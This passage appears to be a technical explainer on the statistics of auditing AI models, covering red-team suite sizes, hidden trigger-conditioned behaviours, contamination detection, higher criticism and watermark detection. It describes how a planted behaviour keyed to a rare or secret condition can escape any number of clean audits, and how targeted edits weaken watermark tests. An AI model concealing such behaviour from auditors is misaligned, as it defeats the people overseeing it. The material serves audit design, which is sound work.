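
Converting each score to a yes or no can make a test less accurate on a batch even when it doesn't change the accuracy on a single response. With a separation of 0.2 and a threshold at the halfway point, accuracy on a single response is 54% with or without the conversion. But for a batch of 100 responses, the auditor's error is about 21% if she keeps only the yes-or-no answers, compared with 16% if she keeps the scores. A score far above the threshold is stronger evidence than one just above it, and keeping only the answers loses that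 information.

A probe, a large neural network, and a second language model that reads activations are all transformations of those activations. If a model's activations have the same distribution for sentences about men and sentences about women, none of these can distinguish the two better than chance. The failure of one linear probe does not show that the distributions are the same, because the inequality limits the best possible test, and the probe may perform much worse than that test.

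The activations are computed from the text, so they cannot carry more information about gender than the text does. Similarly, a later layer cannot carry more information about the text than the full set of activations in an earlier layer. A linear probe may still do better on the later layer, because the model's computation can put the information into a form that a weighted sum can extract.

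## Rare behaviours and the meaning of many clean runs

Some hidden behaviours are easy to recognize but rare. A model may act normally on almost every input but do something on a few that no normal model would do. An auditor who sees this once knows that the model has the behaviour. If she never sees it, she has to work out how likely she would have been to see it if it were there.

Let the signal fraction ε be the probability that a single test run shows the behaviour. Each run is clean with probability 1 − ε, so if the runs are independent,

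chance of n clean runs = (1 − ε)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in one run in a thousand on average, 37% of thousand-run audits will miss it. An auditor needs 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Srivastava gives 2,996, using the approximation ln(20)/ε, where ε is the probability of the behaviour in each run.

### The rule of three

After n clean runs, the auditor can rule out any rate that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate she cannot rule out satisfies (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − ε) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so

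upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Three hundred clean runs bound the rate at about 1%, and 3,000 bound it at about 0.1%.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand publicized the rule in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), at a time when some surgeons claimed that their keyhole operations had no deaths or complications. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the clean record was compatible with a true rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

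The probability that the true rate is below a 95% confidence limit depends partly on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. An analyst who expected the new agent to be similar, and was 95% sure beforehand that its risk was below 0.75%, would now be 95% sure that it was below 0.11%. Both calculations use the same 167 patients, so the lower figure depends heavily on the comparison with the old agent. An auditor who suspects that someone has planted a behaviour in a model seldom has such a comparison.

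### Bounding one model and comparing two

AI developers often test models on red-team suites, collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what eight public safety suites could establish, given the number of prompts in each.

Kaur first asked whether a suite could show that a new model is safer than an old one. If the old model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and the new one to 0.5%, the power to detect the improvement ranged from 14.9% for the smallest suite, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for the largest, with 2,100. These two suites measure unnecessary refusals and multiple-choice knowledge, but the calculation depends only on their size. AdvBench, a widely used suite of 520 harmful requests, had a power of 22.6%. On AdvBench, the old model would give about 5.2 harmful answers and the new one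 about 2.6. That difference of 2.6 is smaller than its standard deviation of 2.8, so it could easily be lost in random variation. For 80% power, she found that each model would need about 3,679 prompts using a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, or 4,670 using a two-sided test.

A suite that is too small to show that one model is safer than another can still show that a model's harm rate is below 1%, because bounding one model's rate takes far fewer prompts. With 95% confidence, a bound of 1% takes only 299 prompts with no harmful answers, and seven of the eight suites have that many prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, its rate on such prompts is below 0.57% with the same confidence. These bounds hold only if the model gives no harmful answers at all, and a model with a true rate of 0.5% would achieve that on AdvBench only 7% of the time.

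| Clean prompts | 95% upper limit on harm rate | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% |

A clean result on 520 prompts is much weaker evidence about rarer harms. It is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps to decide between the two lower rates.

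These figures are calculated as if every prompt were an independent trial, but suites often contain many variations on a few templates. If each template has 25 variants and the correlation between answers within a template is 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the number of prompts by 3.4. AdvBench would then count as about 153 independent prompts, and a clean result would put an upper bound of roughly 2% on the rate.

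### When the behaviour is more common in use than in testing

A clean result puts an upper limit on a behaviour's rate only for inputs like those in the test. If the behaviour depends on something that test inputs rarely contain, it could be common in use however many tests come back clean. Kaur compared the wording of two red-team suites with about 9,000 real messages to chatbots. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the suites' prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but 0.057 to the real messages. Those messages came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how closely the suites resemble real attacks.

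Srivastava analyses this case for a model that behaves differently when its input meets some hidden condition. The condition holds for a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of inputs in use. In one of his examples, a self-driving car's test data contain little snow, but its owner lives where it snows all the time. Each answer has a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as harmful as possible), and L is the difference in average loss between inputs that meet the condition and inputs that do not. The auditor wants to estimate the model's average loss in use, which Srivastava calls its deployment risk.

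He compares this model with a safe one that gives the same answers except when the condition holds. Their deployment risks differ by at least δL. A single test can tell them apart only if its input meets the condition, so the total variation distance for one test is at most ε. By the limit in the previous section, 1 − TV for n tests is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Le Cam's two-point method then gives

average error of any risk estimate, for the worse of the two models ≥ (δL/4) × (1 − ε)ⁿ

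Suppose it snows in one test in a thousand and on half of the owner's trips, and that the car either handles snow perfectly or always fails in it. Then δ is 0.5, L is 1, and the true risk is either 0 or 0.5. The bound on the error is 0.125 before any tests, 0.113 after 100, 0.046 after 1,000 and 0.006 after 3,000. The bound is somewhat loose, because with no tests an auditor's best guess is 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 either way. The version of Le Cam's method in the previous section gives exactly this figure because it has a factor of 1/2 instead of 1/4.

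### Why choosing queries adaptively does not help in the worst case

An auditor who picks each query after reading the earlier answers might hope to find the condition sooner. Srivastava constructs a case where she cannot. A random-looking function assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the model misbehaves only on inputs whose number is below ε. Any new input she tries has probability ε of being one of these, and clean answers give no hint about where to look next. Her chance of finding one in n queries is therefore at most nε, and the error of her risk estimate is at least

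(εL/4) × (1 − nε)

This bound has ε where the earlier one had δ, which makes it far smaller. With ε = 0.001, L = 1 and 100 queries, it is about 0.0002, compared with 0.113 for the car. It is smaller because a condition scattered at random over all inputs is, on average, as rare in use as in testing. The result shows that clever searching may be no better than random sampling. To show that it can also leave a large risk undetected, Srivastava has to assume that someone holds a secret key for producing inputs that set off the behaviour, and that finding such an input without the key would take an infeasible amount of computation.

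### What the auditor can gain from knowing where to look

Both bounds describe a worst case, and Srivastava notes that they do not imply that ordinary trained models are like this. They require the model to behave exactly like a safe one whenever the condition is absent. If it instead shifted some measurable score on every input, like the secret loyalty in the previous section, an auditor who knew what to measure could detect it with enough responses, without ever meeting the condition. (The next section covers fainter traces that only some items carry.)

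The bounds also assume that the auditor has no idea what condition triggers the behaviour. If she can list 50 candidates, including the right one, and can write inputs that meet each, she needs 50 tests for a behaviour that always appears under its condition. If it appears half the time, five tests per candidate, or 250 in total, give her a 97% chance of seeing it. Random sampling would need thousands of tests if the condition held for one input in a thousand.

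Skilled attackers can have a similar advantage. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Failure is therefore nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If the unsafe model's harm rate were 0.1% and the safe model's were 0.05%, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. But if the campaign succeeded against 85% of safe models, failure would be only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model, so the auditor needs to know both success rates. She must also count the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers before it.

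Access to the model's activations could help in another way, if a probe can read from them whether the hidden condition holds. Srivastava defines the probe's quality γ as the share of inputs meeting the condition that it flags, minus the share of other inputs that it flags. To estimate the deployment risk to within t, with a probability of failure of at most η, he calculates that it is enough to have

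n ≥ 18 / (γ²t²) × ln(12/η)

inputs from testing and the same number from real use. With a probe that flags 90% of inputs that meet the condition and 10% of those that do not, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 61,700 of each. The formula does not contain ε, which suggests that a probe gets around the problem of rare conditions.

The proof fails, however, when the condition is rare in testing. The auditor has to know how harmful the model is when the condition holds, and Srivastava estimates this from the test inputs that the probe flags. If one test input in a thousand meets the condition, 99% of the flagged inputs are false alarms, and his correction for false alarms would turn a true loss of 1 into an estimate of about 0.01. The probe can still measure how common the condition is in real use, but most of the benefit comes from having real inputs. An auditor who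 has them, can run the model on them and can judge the answers does not need a probe. By Srivastava's own inequality, the average loss on 738 real inputs is accurate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

### Rare answers to the same prompt

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a behaviour can also be rare because a prompt produces it only occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, which gives one answer per request, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

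Angell and colleagues used another model to judge which answers were harmful, and with so many samples, even rare mistakes by that judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of the requests would have at least one flagged answer from these mistakes alone. The judge's false alarm rate is probably lower than that, since it flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests when the model being tested was Olmo-3-7B. But a behaviour this rare is "unmistakable" only if the judge almost never errs.

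Access to the model's internals can greatly reduce the number of samples an auditor needs. Angell and colleagues altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and then corrected for the change, a method called importance sampling. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered model gives it half the time. Each occurrence counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 samples the answer appears about 250 times, so the average over all 500 is about 0.0001, the correct rate. An auditor who drew 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of never seeing the answer. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

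Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, changed the model's weights instead. For events rarer than one in ten million, such as certain tokens appearing in the output, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. They also describe the main danger of importance sampling, which is that if the altered model seldom produces some of the original's failures, the estimate may miss them or jump when one finally appears.

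These methods estimate how often a given prompt leads to a harmful answer, so they do not find a hidden condition that the prompt fails to meet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to untested prompts. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour and extrapolate from the ten highest values. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. But they assume that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is false in the case of the car in the snow.

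### Queries that carry no signal

An auditor may also have other models to compare with the one she is examining. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, trained 100 versions of a small language model on online questions and answers. For half of them, the training data included questions about politics. They sent all the versions the same queries, converted the answers into lists of numbers, and used the distances between these lists to train a classifier that labels new models.

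Some queries reveal nothing about the difference between the two groups. If a share ρ of queries are uninformative, the chance that n randomly chosen queries are all useless is ρⁿ, the same formula as for clean runs with ρ in place of 1 − ε. If the models differ in r separate ways, each with its own share of uninformative queries, the chance of missing at least one of them is at most the sum of r such terms. Helm and colleagues prove that the probability of being unable to beat chance is at most this sum plus a second term, which shrinks as the number of labelled models grows. To keep the total below 5%, with half of that allowed for each part, it is enough to have

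n ≥ ln(0.025/r) / ln(ρ)

queries, where ρ is the largest of the r shares, and enough labelled models to make the second term small.

They estimated ρ at 0.48 for the political training data, 0.41 for a hidden instruction to recommend natural and time-tested products, and 0.69 for chatbots with access to confidential company documents. They estimated r as 1 in each case, so the formula gives six, five and ten queries. These numbers are low partly because half of the queries in each task were about the relevant subject. If only one query in a thousand were informative, the formula would give about 3,700.

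More queries cannot make up for having too few labelled models. In a simulation where the label depended on ten features, a classifier given 100 labelled models stayed near chance no matter how many queries it used, because the features could combine in 1,024 ways.

Helm and colleagues also tried using only queries chosen to be irrelevant, such as trivia questions with no connection to politics. The classifiers still did better than chance on all three tasks. The political training data, for example, had slightly changed the models' answers to unrelated questions. Srivastava's worst case requires models to behave identically outside the condition, and these models did not, although nobody had trained them to hide the difference.

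## Weak traces spread through mostly clean data

Some hidden properties leave traces that are both rare and hard to recognize. For example, developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions, and copies of those questions can end up in the training data of new models. A model trained on a question may answer it well without the skill that the benchmark measures. An auditor who suspects a leak can check how predictable each question's text is to the model, because text from the training data tends to be more predictable. But a question that was not in the training data may be predictable too, and perhaps only a few of the questions leaked. A single question cannot show whether there was a leak, so the auditor has to look for a slight difference between the whole benchmark and questions that she knows were not in the training data.

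### Separability and the square-root boundary

Suppose a question's predictability is low, medium or high. Clean questions are low 50% of the time, medium 30% and high 20%, while leaked questions are low 20% of the time, medium 30% and high 50%. These are the same percentages as in the earlier example of probe scores, but now only a fraction ε of the questions are leaked, and the auditor does not know which ones.

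Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of an outcome x for clean and leaked questions. The separability ρ is given by

ρ² = the sum over all x of (q(x) − p(x))² / p(x)

Statisticians call ρ² the chi-square distance. The low band contributes 0.3²/0.5, or 0.18, the high band contributes 0.3²/0.2, or 0.45, and the middle band contributes nothing. So ρ² is 0.63 and ρ is about 0.79. Because each squared difference is divided by p(x), a difference of the same size adds more to ρ² where clean questions are rare.

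Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, use ρ to derive a limit on every possible test. For one question, the likelihood ratio between a partly leaked benchmark and a clean one is 1 + ε(q(x)/p(x) − 1). Over clean questions this ratio averages 1, and its square averages 1 + ε²ρ². With n independent questions the ratios multiply, so the square of the product averages (1 + ε²ρ²)ⁿ, and its variance is that number minus 1. The total variation distance is half the average distance of the ratio from 1, which is at most half its standard deviation. Therefore

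power − false-alarm rate ≤ ½ × √[(1 + ε²ρ²)ⁿ − 1]

When ερ is small, the right-hand side depends almost entirely on the product ε·ρ·√n. If that product is close to zero, no test has power noticeably above its false-alarm rate. For example, if 1% of 100 questions leaked, the product is 0.08, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has at most 9% power.

A test can also come close to this limit without knowing which questions leaked. The auditor adds up q(x)/p(x) over the whole benchmark, so that each question counts 0.4, 1 or 2.5 depending on its band. In large samples with a small ε and 5% false alarms, this test has a power of 26% when ε·ρ·√n is 1 and 80% when it is 2.49. The number of questions she needs is therefore

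n ≈ [(z(a) + z(b)) / (ερ)]²

which comes to about 98,000 if 1% of them leaked.

If leaked questions left an unmistakable trace, she would need only 161 questions for an 80% chance of seeing at least one trace. Halving the leaked share doubles that number, to about 320, but quadruples the number needed when the trace is ambiguous, to about 390,000. The smallest share she can detect with n questions therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n for an unmistakable trace and only 1/√n for an ambiguous one. With 10,000 questions, the smallest detectable shares are about 0.016% and 3.1%, respectively.

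### What happens as the overlap vanishes

The faster rate replaces the square-root rate when clean items almost never look like leaked ones. Suppose a model can complete every leaked question word for word, and can do the same for a share c of clean questions by luck. Then ρ² is 1/c − 1. If c is 20%, ρ is 2 and the formula gives about 15,500 questions for a 1% leak. If c is 1%, ρ is about 10 and the number of questions falls to roughly 620.

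If c is 0.01%, ρ is 100 and the formula gives six questions, which is far too few because a sample of six has only a 6% chance of containing a leaked question. Once lucky completions are much rarer than leaked questions, the auditor mainly needs a sample large enough to include a leaked question, so the number she needs is again proportional to 1/ε. When c reaches zero, ρ is infinite and a single completion proves the leak. Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, show that this kind of proof is possible even if only part of the signal takes values that clean data never take. One such item is enough, provided the sample is large enough to contain one.

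A large ρ can therefore overstate what a test can detect in a given sample. For two bell curves with separation s, ρ² is e^(s²) − 1, so ρ is about 0.2 when s is 0.2, 7 when s is 2, and 3,000 when s is 4. Most of that last value comes from scores near 8, which even a leaked item reaches only about three times in 100,000.

### A few strongly shifted items

The question of how strong a rare signal has to be has an exact answer for bell curves in very large samples. Suppose most of n scores follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fraction ε of them follow the same curve shifted up by s. Write

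ε = n^(−β) and s = √(2r × ln n)

where β, between ½ and 1, measures how rare the shifted items are, and r measures how strong the shift is. The largest of n clean scores is roughly √(2 ln n), so r = 1 means that a typical shifted item is about as high as the highest clean one. The smallest detectable r is

β − ½, if β is between ½ and ¾

(1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between ¾ and 1

Above this boundary, the false-alarm and miss rates of the best test both tend to zero as n grows. Below it, the two rates add up to nearly 1 for every test, as they do for guessing. Yuri Ingster proved this in the 1990s, and Jiashun Jin later proved it independently. Cai and Wu call this threshold the Ingster–Donoho–Jin boundary.

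The first line of the formula is the condition ε·ρ·√n = 1 in another form, because ρ is close to n^r for these curves. The second line applies when most of ρ comes from scores too high to appear in the sample, and it requires a larger shift than that condition does. With one shifted item in a sample of a million, ε·ρ·√n reaches 1 at a shift of 3.7, but the true boundary is at 5.3.

| Shifted items in a million | Shift at the boundary, in standard deviations | Effect on the average, in its own standard deviations |
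|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 2.63 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 3.11 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 5.26 | 0.005 |

A test based on the average misses such signals. Thirty-two items shifted by 2.63 raise the sum of a million scores by 84, but the sum of a million clean scores has a standard deviation of 1,000. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test's power is about 6%. The power of the average depends on ε·s·√n, whereas the limit depends on ε·ρ·√n. For a shift of 0.2, s and ρ are almost equal, so the average is close to the best test. For a shift of 2.63, ρ is 31.6, so the average uses a twelfth of the available separability.

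The highest scores are more informative because clean items seldom reach them. If the 32 items are shifted by 4 standard deviations, about five of them are expected to score above 5, compared with about 0.3 of the 999,968 clean items. An auditor who reports a signal when at least two scores exceed 5 has a false-alarm rate of about 3% and a power of about 97%. A test based on the average score is still nearly useless, with a power of 6%.

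At 2.63, exactly on the boundary, looking at extremes helps much less. A test based on the single highest score has a power of about 15%, and the chi-square distance bound limits any test with 5% false alarms to a power of at most 71%. The theory describes what happens as n grows without limit and does not cover the boundary itself. In *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) warn that the sample sizes needed near the boundary can be enormous.

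### Higher criticism

The auditor seldom knows how many items carry a signal or how strong it is, so she does not know how far out to look. Donoho and Jin's solution builds on a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce about 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the number of significant results, and called this second level of testing "higher criticism", a term from biblical scholarship. For a significance level t, the statistic is

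HC(t) = √n × (share of items significant at level t − t) / √[t(1 − t)]

Tukey suggested that a value of 2 or more points to a real effect somewhere. The psychologist's was −0.4.

Donoho and Jin's higher criticism statistic is the largest excess of significant items, measured in standard deviations, over all significance levels up to a maximum such as ½. In one of their simulations, 1,000 of a million scores are shifted by 2.04. The average of all the scores should be about 2.0 standard deviations above its clean value. The expected excess of significant items is 2.8 standard deviations at the 5% level and 4.6 at the 0.1% level. Because higher criticism is the maximum over all these levels, the auditor doesn't have to choose the better one.

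Searching over many levels also makes false alarms more likely, so the decision threshold has to be higher than Tukey's 2. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, put it at about 3.3 for 5% false alarms with 125,000 items. This threshold is for a version that ignores the smallest p-values, where an item's p-value is the chance that a clean item would score at least as high. If those p-values were included, the threshold would be about 4.7, because a single freak score can make the statistic very large.

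Higher criticism detects every signal above the boundary as n grows, without using ε or s. The highest score alone does equally well only if β is at least ¾, which means at most 32 shifted items in a million. When signals are weaker and more numerous, the evidence lies among scores that are high but not extreme. In very large samples, scores around 2s provide the strongest evidence. Shifted items are most common around s, but too many clean items also score there for the excess to be noticeable.

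Cai and Wu extend these results to many other distributions. They find that if the shifts vary in size, the boundary typically depends only on the largest. But higher criticism needs a single score for each item. Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, points out that reducing complex data to one number can discard information, and that there may be no score with which higher criticism reaches the limit.

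The choice between adding up scores and comparing their whole distribution matters for detecting watermarks in AI-written text. The Gumbel-max watermark uses a secret key to give every possible token a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and makes the model favour tokens with high numbers. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether they are unusually high. If a person rewrites part of the text, the new tokens carry no signal. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, measured how much this weakens existing tests on 400-token passages at a 1% false alarm rate. Replacing 5% of the tokens with synonyms cut the power from 87.8% to 64.7%. When the replaced 5% were the tokens with the strongest signal, the power fell to 30.2%.

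The watermark is also weak wherever the model is nearly certain of the next token, because the secret numbers then have little influence on which token is chosen. Li and colleagues prove that tests that add up the scores fail in some cases where a better test succeeds. For a text of 10,000 tokens where the model is 99% sure of each one, their formulas imply that adding up the scores works only if nearly all the tokens are unedited, while the best test needs only about one in ten to be unedited (ignoring constant factors). They reach this lower limit with a test that is related to higher criticism and does not require knowing how much of the text someone has edited.

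### Auditing a benchmark for leaked questions

Leak detection has a poor record. In tests of 25 models by Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, only 201 of 335 audit results were correct. Shihab and colleagues, who cite these tests, asked whether an auditor could predict an audit's statistical power before running it, and so know how to interpret a null result.

She cannot calculate ρ directly because she does not know p(x) and q(x). But she can measure the efficacy of a particular score on controls, which are texts that she knows the model has or has not seen:

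efficacy = |average for seen texts − average for unseen texts| / standard deviation for unseen texts

Efficacy is at most ρ, and it equals ρ only if the score ranks and weights the evidence perfectly. Replacing ρ with the efficacy gives the sample size for a test based on the average score. With an efficacy of 0.5 and 1,000 questions, the smallest leak the test can detect with 80% power is about 16% of the benchmark. With an efficacy of 0.1 and 500 questions, the same approximation gives a power of only about 72% even if the entire benchmark leaked.

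Shihab and colleagues used five scores based on the probabilities a model assigns to a text's tokens. They measured efficacy on one set of texts, then mixed seen and unseen texts from another set in known proportions and ran many simulated audits. In each audit, they compared the average score of the suspect texts with that of 250 unseen ones, then shuffled the labels 199 times to check how often chance alone produced a gap as large.

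For six combinations of model and text source, the predictions explained 83% to 98% of the variation in observed power (R²). They were less accurate where power was between 20% and 90%, with typical errors of 6 to 25 percentage points. The seen and unseen texts also differed in content, so the result shows that efficacy predicts the power to tell the two sets apart, whatever the reason for the difference.

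For a cleaner test, the researchers took texts from a single source, split them at random, and trained the model further on one half. Nine of twelve combinations passed their validity checks. For each of the nine, they used the simple formula to choose an audit size that should detect a 20% leak with 80% power. The formula gave sizes between 14 and 72 texts, and the observed power was below the target in every case, ranging from 1% to 74%. In the eight cases where they could estimate the number of texts needed, the formula typically gave about 59% of that number.

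The 1% came from a score that worked on the control texts but not on the audit texts. In the other eight cases, power was between 61% and 74%. Shihab and colleagues suspect that this was due to a cautious test and the bell-curve approximation, which is least accurate in small samples, but they did not separate the two effects.

Part of the shortfall probably arises because the formula uses only the spread of clean scores. In one of the nine cases, the efficacy was 2.6 and the formula gave a sample size of 26 texts. With a 20% leak, an audit of that size contains about five leaked texts on average but may easily contain three or seven, which makes the average score vary more. If seen and unseen texts have equally variable scores, this extra variation alone would reduce the power from 80% to about 72%; the observed power was 62%. Currie's detection limit avoids this error because it uses a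 separate standard deviation for when the signal is present.

The researchers replaced the formula with a planner that simulates the audit. It resamples scores from the controls, builds artificial audits of different sizes, runs the real test on each, and finds the smallest size that reliably reaches 80% power. It then checks that size on unused controls and increases it if necessary. In eight of the nine cases, the planner chose sizes from 30 to 120 texts, and power ranged from 78.5% to 92%. Six of the eight reached the 80% target, and the other two were too close to it to tell whether they did. In the ninth case, where the formula had prescribed 22 texts and power was only 1%, the planner did not recommend any size.

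The planner's audits typically used about a third more texts than necessary, a modest excess given that the auditor knows the test's power in advance. The planner's guarantee still depends on the controls resembling the texts under audit. An outsider examining a closed model generally has no texts that she knows were in or out of its training data, so she cannot measure efficacy without further assumptions.

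### Certifying the size of a leak

A significant test result shows that the suspect questions differ from clean ones, but not how many leaked. Shihab and colleagues devised a certificate that gives a lower limit on the leaked share with 95% confidence. It requires scores between 0 and 1 and makes no assumption about how they vary. The limit is the gap between the suspect and clean average scores, minus a safety margin for each group, divided by a deliberately high estimate of the gap between seen and clean texts.

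With 512 suspect texts and 250 clean ones, these margins add up to 0.17. In the first six model and text combinations, the gap between fully seen and clean texts was only 0.11 to 0.26, so a 20% leak would raise the suspect average by at most about 0.05. That is well within the margins, and the certificate never reported a leak above zero at that size. Certifying a 20% leak with the widest gap would take 3,500 texts in each group, and certifying a 10% leak with the narrowest gap would take 79,000. A positive certificate would be strong evidence of a leak, but at ordinary audit sizes a certificate of zero is almost no evidence against one.

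### Which leaks leave a trace

The form in which a question leaks affects how easily a test can separate it from questions the model hasn't seen. Shihab and colleagues further trained Pythia-160m, an open model with 160 million parameters, on ordinary text mixed with material from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. In some runs they added four copies of each question with its answer, either verbatim, paraphrased, or with the words shuffled. In others they added only the answers. For each of five random seeds, they also trained a matching model on the same ordinary text without the leak. They measured how much the leak widened the gap between exposed and held-out questions, in standard deviations.

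The average was 1.01 for verbatim copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, 0.44 for shuffled words and −0.01 for answers alone. Using these averages as efficacies in the simple formula, detecting a 20% leak with 80% power takes about 150 questions for verbatim copies, 315 for paraphrases and 800 for shuffled words, while no number of questions is enough for answers alone. The matching models that had never seen the answers showed the same gap that had seemed to give the answer-only leak an efficacy of 0.19. An audit with these scores could therefore pass a benchmark whose answers had leaked.

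The forms of leak ranked in the same order for all five seeds, but the comparison between them is not exact. Only 138 of the 200 questions had an acceptable paraphrase, so the models in that group were trained on less leaked text. The differences between neighbouring forms were also not individually significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This experiment used only Pythia-160m, a small model, and the largest model in the study had about 1.4 billion parameters, so the efficacies may be quite different for current commercial models.

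## How the limit works for probes of a model's internal states

Running a probe on ordinary text is much like looking for leaked benchmark questions, because only a few of the sentences carry any signal. Here each sentence has a label, such as "woman" or "man", and the auditor tests whether the probe's scores are related to the labels. Hai and Li worked out the best AUC that any probe can reach on a mixture of informative and uninformative sentences, and from that derived the smallest share of informative sentences that an audit can detect.

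### The best AUC on a mixture

In their model, a fraction ε of the texts are marked, meaning they contain a word such as "woman" or "man" that reveals the group. The activations of the marked texts form two clusters, one for each group, with separation s. The remaining texts are neutral, like "The individual arrived early". Their labels are random, and their activations form a third cluster halfway between the other two.

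A linear probe with the best possible weights gives each text one score. The average score, in units of the spread within a cluster, is s/2 for marked texts about women, −s/2 for marked texts about men, and 0 for neutral texts.

To find the best AUC, compare a random text labelled "woman" with a random text labelled "man". With probability ε² both texts are marked. Their average scores then differ by s, and the pair comes out in the right order with probability Φ(s/√2), as it does for two bell curves. With probability 2ε(1 − ε) only one of them is marked, so the difference is s/2 and the probability of the right order falls to Φ(s/(2√2)). If neither is marked, the order is a coin toss. Adding up the cases gives

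best AUC = ε²Φ(s/√2) + 2ε(1 − ε)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − ε)²/2

| Separation (s) | 3% marked | 10% marked | 30% marked | All marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.508 | 0.527 | 0.581 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.516 | 0.551 | 0.647 | 0.921 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.581 | 0.722 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.530 | 0.595 | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| 40 | 0.530 | 0.595 | 0.755 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are the same to three decimals. Once the clusters are far apart, almost every pair with at least one marked text is ranked correctly, and further separation cannot raise the AUC above 1 − (1 − ε)²/2. If 30% of the texts are marked, the limit is 0.755, however clearly the model represents gender.

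A more complicated classifier would not help. For a text with score x, the likelihood ratio between the two labels is

[ε e^(sx/2 − s²/8) + 1 − ε] / [ε e^(−sx/2 − s²/8) + 1 − ε]

As x rises, the numerator of this fraction grows and the denominator shrinks, so the ratio always rises with the score. By Neyman and Pearson's result, the linear score therefore ranks texts as well as possible. This argument requires the neutral cluster to lie exactly halfway between the others. If it does not, a nonlinear classifier may do slightly better.

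### The smallest detectable share of marked texts

As before, a test based on the AUC needs a true AUC at least (z(a) + z(b))/√(3n) above 0.5 if the two classes are the same size. When s is small, both Φ terms are close to straight lines, and the excess over 0.5 simplifies to εs/(2√π). Setting this equal to the required excess and solving for ε gives the threshold

ε* ≈ 2.05 × (z(a) + z(b)) / (s√n)

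Hai and Li give this formula in their abstract. Halving the separation or cutting the sample to a quarter doubles the share of marked texts the auditor needs.

The formula holds only for weak signals, though, and every separation they measured on their template sentences was above 8. The AUC cannot keep rising in proportion to s, because it is the fraction of pairs ranked in the right order and cannot exceed 1. The next table compares the formula with the exact law for 300 held-out texts, a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power.

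| Separation (s) | Share needed, weak-signal formula | Share needed, exact AUC law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 60% |
| 1 | 29% | 31% |
| 2 | 15% | 16% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 8.7% |
| 40 | 0.7% | 8.7% |

The formula underestimates how many marked texts an auditor needs, by a factor of 3 at a separation of 10 and about 12 at a separation of 40.

For large separations, the excess over 0.5 is roughly ε, so the threshold becomes (z(a) + z(b))/√(3n) and no longer depends on the model. With 300 texts, the threshold is about 5.5% marked texts for 50% power and 8.3% for 80% power, while the exact law gives 5.7% and 8.7%. Hai and Li note this when they discuss their language models, and the audit procedure at the end of their paper uses the exact law. For a large separation, that procedure requires about 2,360 held-out texts to reach 80% power when 3% of texts are marked, and about 21,000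 when 1% are marked.

### Six models and four attributes

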